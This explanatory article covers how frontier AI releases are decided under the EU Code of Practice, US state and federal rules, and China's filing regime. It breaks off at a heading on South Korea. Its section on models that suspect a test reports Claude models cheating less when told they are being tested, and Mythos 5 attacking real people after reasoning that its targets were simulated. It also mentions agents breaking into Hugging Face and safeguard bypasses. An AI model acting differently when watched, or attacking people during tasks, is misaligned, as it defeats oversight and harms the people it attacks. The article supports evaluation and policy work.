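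The article imposes a duty to assess and mitigate risks, but it doesn't expressly forbid the release of a model whose risks are too high, and it doesn't define "too high". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, forbids such releases by companies that sign it and requires them to define "too high" themselves. Under Measure 4.2 of its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory may proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

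According to the European Commission, the Code adds nothing to the duties in the Act. If so, the rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks must already be implicit in Article 55. This reading is reasonable, since a company that knowingly releases such a model has hardly mitigated the risk. But a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the article requires it only to reduce risks, never to withhold a model.

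### From a list of risks to a decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at programming. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps come from the Code.

The company first identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public mental health. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang with little technical skill using the model to break into hospital networks and lock patient records until the hospital pays.

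The company then gathers evidence from sources such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts, and from testing the model. It builds 40 simulated hospital networks and counts how many the model can break into when the person directing it has no expertise. The Code also requires open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks can only reveal dangers that somebody has already thought of.

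Next, the company models how the ability would lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It guesses that 200 gangs a year might attack European hospitals, and that 2% would succeed without the model and 5% with it. The model would then add six successful attacks a year. If each costs €5 million, the expected extra damage is €30 million a year. All these inputs are uncertain, and the Code also allows an estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

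To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the model with tiers it has defined. A tier is a measurable level of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so the company has to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has. In this example, the second tier starts where a model can break into half of the simulated networks. The new model breaks into 17 of 40, or 42.5%.

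That result is below the second tier, but the company must apply a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and protections that fail. The company's earlier models gained up to ten percentage points after release as people built better tools around them, so it adds ten points, gets 52.5%, and treats the model as having reached the second tier.

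A model that reaches a tier can still be released if protections make the risk acceptable. The company must have set out in advance which protections each tier requires, such as filters on requests or checks on who its customers are. It adds these protections, asks testers to try to get around them, and repeats the assessment. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must withhold the model or restrict access until the risk is acceptable.

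Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a decision of this kind in 2025, before the Code existed. It had reserved stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was this dangerous, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's explanation in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

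### The company sets its own limit

The invented company chose the 40 networks, the 50% mark and the ten-point margin itself. A rival could set the mark at 80% and release an equally capable model with fewer protections. Real companies have the same freedom. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google defines its own "Critical Capability Levels" and its own approach to mitigation. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections.

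The Code restrains this freedom mainly by making the company commit to its criteria in writing. A signatory must set out and justify its tiers in a Safety and Security Framework, which it must finish at least two weeks before it releases the model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of its completion, so it should have the criteria about a week before the release at the latest. If the company later moves its mark from 50% to 60%, it must log and explain the change. The AI Office can object that the new mark is too lenient, but the Code sets no figure against which to judge it.

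The Code is also meant to separate the people who judge the risk from those who want to release the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the Code's model arrangement, the head of research or of product may own the risk, but the executive who monitors it may not also run research or product development. Both still work for the same company, and if they hold its shares, a delayed release costs them money.

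### What the AI Office receives, and when

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also contain the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only flattering examples. Five samples would probably not reveal a problem that affects one answer in a hundred, but the AI Office can ask for more.

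A signatory has to give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The AI Office might therefore not see the complete test results until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

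This timing gives the AI Office little chance to prevent a bad release, but the report still matters because a company that must explain its decision to a regulator, with the evidence attached, takes a risk if it ignores an alarming result. The size of that risk depends on who reads the report. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

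Signatories publish a summary of the report only if and as far as it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

### Outside evaluators and the exemption for "similarly safe" models

Both a signatory's own staff and independent outside evaluators must normally test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and may not depend on the signatory financially. The signatory must give them enough access to the model, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise they might learn only that the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, without finding out whether it could.

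The first of two exceptions applies when a company searches early for qualified outside evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It may then proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the invented example, it could use a margin of 15 points instead of ten.

The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must expect no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor, harmless increases, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a model that its developer advertises as a leap in ability should not.

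This exemption saves work that would add little, but it depends on the quality of the earlier model's assessment. The earlier model must have completed the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A model from before that date can serve as the safety benchmark without having gone through the process, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

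### Who signed, and what binds the others

The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Euronews reported in August 2025 that Meta said the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

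A company that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The European Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by other means. It could use a single limit on expected deaths instead of tiers, and try to persuade the Commission that this is adequate. It wouldn't have promised to follow Measure 4.2 or to send a Model Report on release day. Signing brings more predictability, because the Commission then concentrates on whether the company follows the Code. A signatory can still be found in breach of the Act, however, because according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

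For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine both signatories and non-signatories.

### Google's case for releasing Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 and published its reasoning in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers the same four risks as the Code. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it explains how someone could use the model to cause harm, assesses the model against Google's Critical Capability Levels, describes the outside testing and reaches a conclusion. It separately examines how well the model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around its safety rules.

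A model that could do most AI research by itself might help produce far more capable successors before anyone had prepared safeguards for them. Google's assessment, for example, therefore includes a threshold for whether the model significantly accelerates AI research and development from end to end. Google found that the model is automating some components of the work but that humans remain involved, and concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration.

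That conclusion is plausible, but an outsider would struggle to check it. Google chose the threshold, and much of the evidence about how its researchers work is inside the company. "Significant" also leaves room for judgement. If each new model automates a few more components, it may not be obvious which release crosses the threshold. The Code's safety margin is meant for this problem, but it only helps if the company decides in advance how much automation is too much.

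Google also assessed the model for cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model follows the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. Good results on tests like these are reassuring only for the situations the company thought to try.

On 30 September, Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that people who defend computer networks would get the model first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. If any of the first users were in the EU, Google had probably placed the model on the market in September, and its Model Report would have been due then.

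### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

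| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the test can't rule out | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real number of failures may be much lower than the last column shows, or even zero, but the trials can't establish that. Whether 1,000 failures a day would be tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. Clumsy summaries would annoy people, but a single set of working instructions for a dangerous pathogen could be a disaster. To rule out more than one such failure a day, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

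These figures assume the trials are independent. If the developer wrote 30 requests and tried 100 slight variations of each, all the variations of a given request might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials would count as only 30, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 9.5%.

They also assume that the tests resemble actual use, but tests rarely resemble what an attacker does. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the model's safeguards, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. An attacker who tries 50,000 would almost certainly find one, and could then reuse it and post it online. The failure rate from random testing would then no longer predict how often the safeguards fail in actual use.

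Developers therefore ask skilled testers to look for failures instead of sampling at random. This finds more failures, but when the testers find none, it is hard to estimate how likely a failure is. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, found that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. That increase is progress against casual attackers, but it does much less to stop a gang prepared to spend a month.

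### Models that suspect a test

deVadoss's concern about systems that detect a test applies especially to frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December account of pre-release tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, adds to the evidence that frontier models often suspect that they are being evaluated. In the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

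A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for such changes in Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judging model found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader can't correct a test result without knowing whether it is too good or too bad.

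A small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task and was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the pattern is general, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could understate the rate of cheating by a factor of almost five.

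A model can also behave worse in a test because it believes that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that a model attempted on real people during a test. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

One response is to read the reasoning that models write out before they act, but that reasoning can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Someone who relied only on the written reasoning could mistake such an attack for a harmless exercise.

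### Weak attempts and short deadlines

Testing for a dangerous ability differs from testing for bad behaviour. A model that designs a working cyberattack clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too. The testers might have given it too little time, withheld a tool that a real attacker would use, or worded the task badly. The Code calls the effort to bring out a model's full abilities "elicitation", and requires signatories to match at least the skill of the attackers in their scenarios. A company that worries about a hostile government's hackers would therefore have to test the model about as skilfully as those hackers could.

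A company has commercial reasons not to test too hard for dangerous abilities, because a low score makes the release easier to justify and avoids the cost of further protections. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a low score, but they depend on the company for access. They may also test a different version from the one the company releases. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested whether an early snapshot refused harmful requests, while most of the card's results come from the final version.

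The time available limits what either group can find. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, including the time to design the tests, run them and analyse the results. Four weeks may be enough to run a set of hacking tasks, but it is very little time to find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, because the researchers would have to recruit volunteers and wait for cells to grow. The figure is only an example, so a company could defend a shorter period if it had suitable tests ready.

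Even a well-run test may measure the wrong thing. Ho and Berg ask whether companies' biology tests show that a model could help an amateur develop a weapon, or only that it can answer hard questions about biology. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026) say that better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed.

### Is safety a property of the model?

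The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even better tests could not establish whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. Their AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

Their main example is phishing, where criminals send emails that lure people to a fake website. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline with a link to click. It is malicious because of the website, which isn't in the model's input. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about biology. If the harm depends on facts outside the model, then testing and training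 the model can't establish whether it is safe to release.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, such as in email scanners. They think testers should assess what risk a model adds to that from existing models and tools, and use the results to warn defenders early. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that finds a dangerous use it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look.

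The essay is mainly about misuse, where its argument is strongest. It accepts exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and says that the argument applies less strongly to accidents. The argument is weaker still for a model that causes harm without a malicious user. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had disguised a harmful request as an innocent one. The problem was the agents' own conduct, which a developer can change through training. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to the essay, argues more broadly that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

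Safety engineers have long assessed systems in the context where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the assessment of a self-driving car, which covers the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, with work on frontier models, which typically isn't tied to a particular application. The developer of a frontier model can't list all its uses in the same way. The Code partly addresses context by directing signatories to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available to it.

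Developers can also control part of the context through staged access. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to network defenders first, so they had about two weeks to look for weaknesses before attackers could use the same model. This approach fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because the decision depends on who has the model and what defences exist. The protection is temporary, however, and two weeks may be too short for a hospital to repair its old software. Staged access also works poorly for a model that people can download, since the first person to receive a copy can pass it on.

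Safety margins address a different problem, the uncertainty about how others will use or extend a model. A company can assume that attackers will get somewhat more out of the model than its testers did, but it needs a basis for deciding how much more. In the invented example, ten percentage points was a sensible margin because earlier models had improved by that much. No such record exists for a risk that has never materialised, and a margin on a test score doesn't help if the test measures the wrong ability.

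A safety case addresses that problem more directly. It is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For the hospital scenario, the company might claim that releasing the model won't lead to more successful attacks. It could support this by arguing that unskilled users can't complete an attack with the model, that filters stop most of those who try, and that staff will notice and block the rest. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. For example, the filters don't help if a gang can spread its requests over fifty accounts so that the requests from each account look harmless.

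The Code doesn't require a safety case by that name, but the Model Report comes close, because the company has to justify its decision and describe what would undermine it. Google's report on Argon likewise lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Outsiders can check a stated assumption more easily than an overall verdict of "acceptable". If a company's case depends on the assumption that its model doesn't behave better when it suspects a test, a simple way to start checking is to add one line to the prompt and see whether the result changes, as in the experiment with Fable 5.2.

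## Which governments outside the EU can hold back a release?

California, New York and South Korea, like the EU, let companies decide whether to release a frontier model. China's internet regulator reviews public chatbots before they launch. The US federal government has no general legal power to approve models, but in June 2026 it made one company withdraw two models and pressed another to limit the release of a third.

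| Government | What the company must do first | Who decides | Can the state say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a report and, if it is a large developer, a safety framework | The developer | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same, and file a disclosure statement if it is a large developer | The developer | Not on safety grounds |
| US federal government | Nothing under any general law; early access is officially voluntary | The developer, sometimes under pressure | It has done so through export controls |
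| China | Complete a security assessment and a filing for a public service | The internet regulator | Yes |
| South Korea | Manage the risks of the largest models and of high-impact uses | The provider | Not beforehand, but it can order a violation to stop |

### The ban that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

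The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. These duties would have applied before release and before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The bill would therefore have covered much of the internal use that the AI Act may miss.

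The invented company whose model could break into 17 of 40 simulated hospital networks expected about €30 million of extra damage a year, far less than $500 million. Under the Californian bill, it would have had to estimate the chance of something much worse, such as a series of attacks that closed many hospitals at once and killed large numbers of patients. The bill didn't specify how small that chance had to be.

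The developer would have made this judgement first. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but given it no role in approving individual models. If the state disagreed with a developer, the Attorney General could have stopped it only by persuading a court to issue an injunction. The court could have considered, among other things, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with comparable models.

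The Attorney General might also have acted too late, because the developer's first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after release. Before then, the Attorney General would have had the redacted safety protocol, but might have learned of an alarming test result only from an employee. The bill protected employees who reported such risks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

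His first objection identified a flaw. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. The agency therefore couldn't have applied the bill to a dangerous model that somebody had trained from scratch for less. The legislature could have fixed this while keeping the ban. The second objection is weaker for the harms the bill covered, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen may be dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

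### What California requires instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the ban with a disclosure requirement. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less, the report covers little more than the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

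Larger developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds and how they review safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. The invented company could release its model on the same day it reported that the model had broken into 42.5% of the hospital networks.

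The law could still stop a release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the company had promised never to release a model that broke into more than 40% of the networks, this release would break the law. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers as a large developer. The company could also relax the limit before the release. On the wording of the law, it could then release the model immediately, because it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons.

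Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and the law gives no official the power to block a release. The law's statement of intent mentions developers "taking due care" but doesn't make this a duty.

### New York repealed its ban

New York's legislature also passed a ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The hospital attacks might have fallen outside the ban even if they caused that much harm, because a gang would be directing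 the model.

The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, as well as penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Deploy" also included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes her objection that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original article, including the ban, with a close copy of California's disclosure rules. The section on violations no longer includes injunctions, and the maximum penalties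 fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new version applies from 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a provision of the state's code, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could file it accurately and then release a model that it knew to be dangerous. If it filed nothing, the regulator could fine it $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty and the costs it owed.

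The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. According to DWT, California's agency has no such broad power. New York may therefore learn more about frontier models over time. A rule letting the office veto a model would be hard to defend, because the legislature had just removed a ban from the same law.

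The federal government may also challenge both states' laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT expects these two states' laws to be prime targets.

### Early access for the federal government

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order directing officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

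Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the government helps to choose the partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. The order is meant to find models like the hospital-hacking one. It probably wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

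The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and it couldn't easily have done so. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order did not invoke one. Without either, courts would have stopped a permit system at once.

### Two models withdrawn and a third restricted

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July. PYMNTS, a business news site, identified the models as Mythos 5 and Fable, and reported that the government was worried about security. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

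Export controls are mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, but they can also restrict what foreign nationals can receive inside the United States. A company that offers a model to anyone with an account can't readily tell which users are foreign. That is probably how Americans could also lose access to a model under a rule about foreigners.

OpenAI came under pressure over its GPT-5.6 models before their public release. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer the models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

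In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. If these criticisms are right, the government could stop a fairly safe model and let a more dangerous one through.

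### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

No published federal rule requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and releasing one without telling anyone would not break the June order. But developers know what happened to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department could use export controls again. That gives a company with billions of dollars at stake a strong reason to ask first, and makes a refusal hard to ignore. So the claim is largely right about the government's power over the leading American companies.

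It is less accurate about the protection that the public gets. A licensing authority normally has to examine every product within its remit, apply a known standard and give reasons for a refusal that a court can review, but the order doesn't oblige the government to examine any model. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so, as Conner points out, outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still keeping the details secret. As a result, the public can't easily tell whether officials approved a new model or did not examine it at all.

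The evidence for the claim also comes mostly from two episodes in June, before the framework was finished. They show what the government can do when alarmed, but not whether it now reviews models routinely, which depends on a document few people have seen.

Export controls are also a poor tool for models that people can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that training produces. Khawam argues that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 withdrawn because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled.

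### Would a real licence be legal?

Congress could require a licence by statute. Without such a statute, an agency that claimed the power to require one would probably face a challenge under the major questions doctrine, by which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

Even a statute could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights.

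American courts distrust rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who issues film permits must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law does not protect it. If judges applied the same rule to model weights, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas supporters of licensing usually want the developer to prove that it is safe.

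Requiring a licence to offer access to a model on the developer's own computers might be easier to defend than requiring one to publish weights, because it looks more like regulating a commercial service. The government would then have more power over hosted models, which are easier to withdraw, than over models with published weights.

### The September accord and proposals for a power to block

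On 29 September 2026, the US administration and leading companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Auditors can find problems that a company has missed, but hiring one doesn't give the government a right to refuse a release.

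US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a model unless it took part and gave the department the information it asked for. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's law sets a maximum of $1 million for a whole violation. The bill as introduced doesn't set a score that a model must achieve, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model with bad results. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent rules, which could include a stricter condition for release.

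Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These controls would apply earlier in development than a rule on release, so they could cover dangers like the Hugging Face break-in. But to block training, a government has to predict what a model will be able to do, which is harder than testing a finished one.

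David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic employs many safety researchers and could probably bear the cost of outside testing more easily than a new competitor. A slower pace at the frontier might also protect its current position. But the plan is aimed at frontier companies, so Anthropic would be among the first that the government could stop, while a small firm that builds products on existing models would have little to fear. A high threshold for coverage and evaluators who don't depend on the companies for their income would make capture less likely.

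### China reviews public services before they open

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer AI-generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots.

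China's filing process works as an approval rather than a notification. The provider submits its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office also reviews it. Officials also put their own questions to the models, according to the Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). If they aren't satisfied, the provider has to improve the service before it can open. The regulator can hold the service back without a court order by not completing the filing.

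Providers test their services against figures in TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets these minimum tests:

| What the provider tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
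| Answers to questions about the listed risks | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The AI Act leaves numbers like these to the provider. With fixed pass marks, a company can't pass its own service by choosing a lower limit, and an official can see at once whether the service has passed. The sample of 1,000 is also large enough to distinguish between services close to the mark. A service that answers 92% of such questions acceptably would pass about 99% of the time, while one at 88% would pass about 3% of the time.

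But a service can score well on average and still fail completely on one risk. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, but some risks need only 20 questions. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of the 20 on such a risk. A service could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point.

Many of the tests concern politics. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A chatbot that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably fail those questions. The limit on refusals stops a provider from passing by blocking every question about Chinese history or government. A good result therefore reflects censorship on the state's behalf as well as respect for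 privacy or less discrimination. The 2024 document doesn't list help with cyberattacks or biological weapons separately, so the hospital-hacking model could do well on the tests.

By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services under the filing system. Companies that build a product on an already filed model can use a simpler local registration. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, for reasons that included missing filings.

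The Measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally, or sell access only abroad, without this review. It may also be able to publish a model's weights before any filing, since a downloadable file may not count as a service.

### South Korea's duties without prior approval

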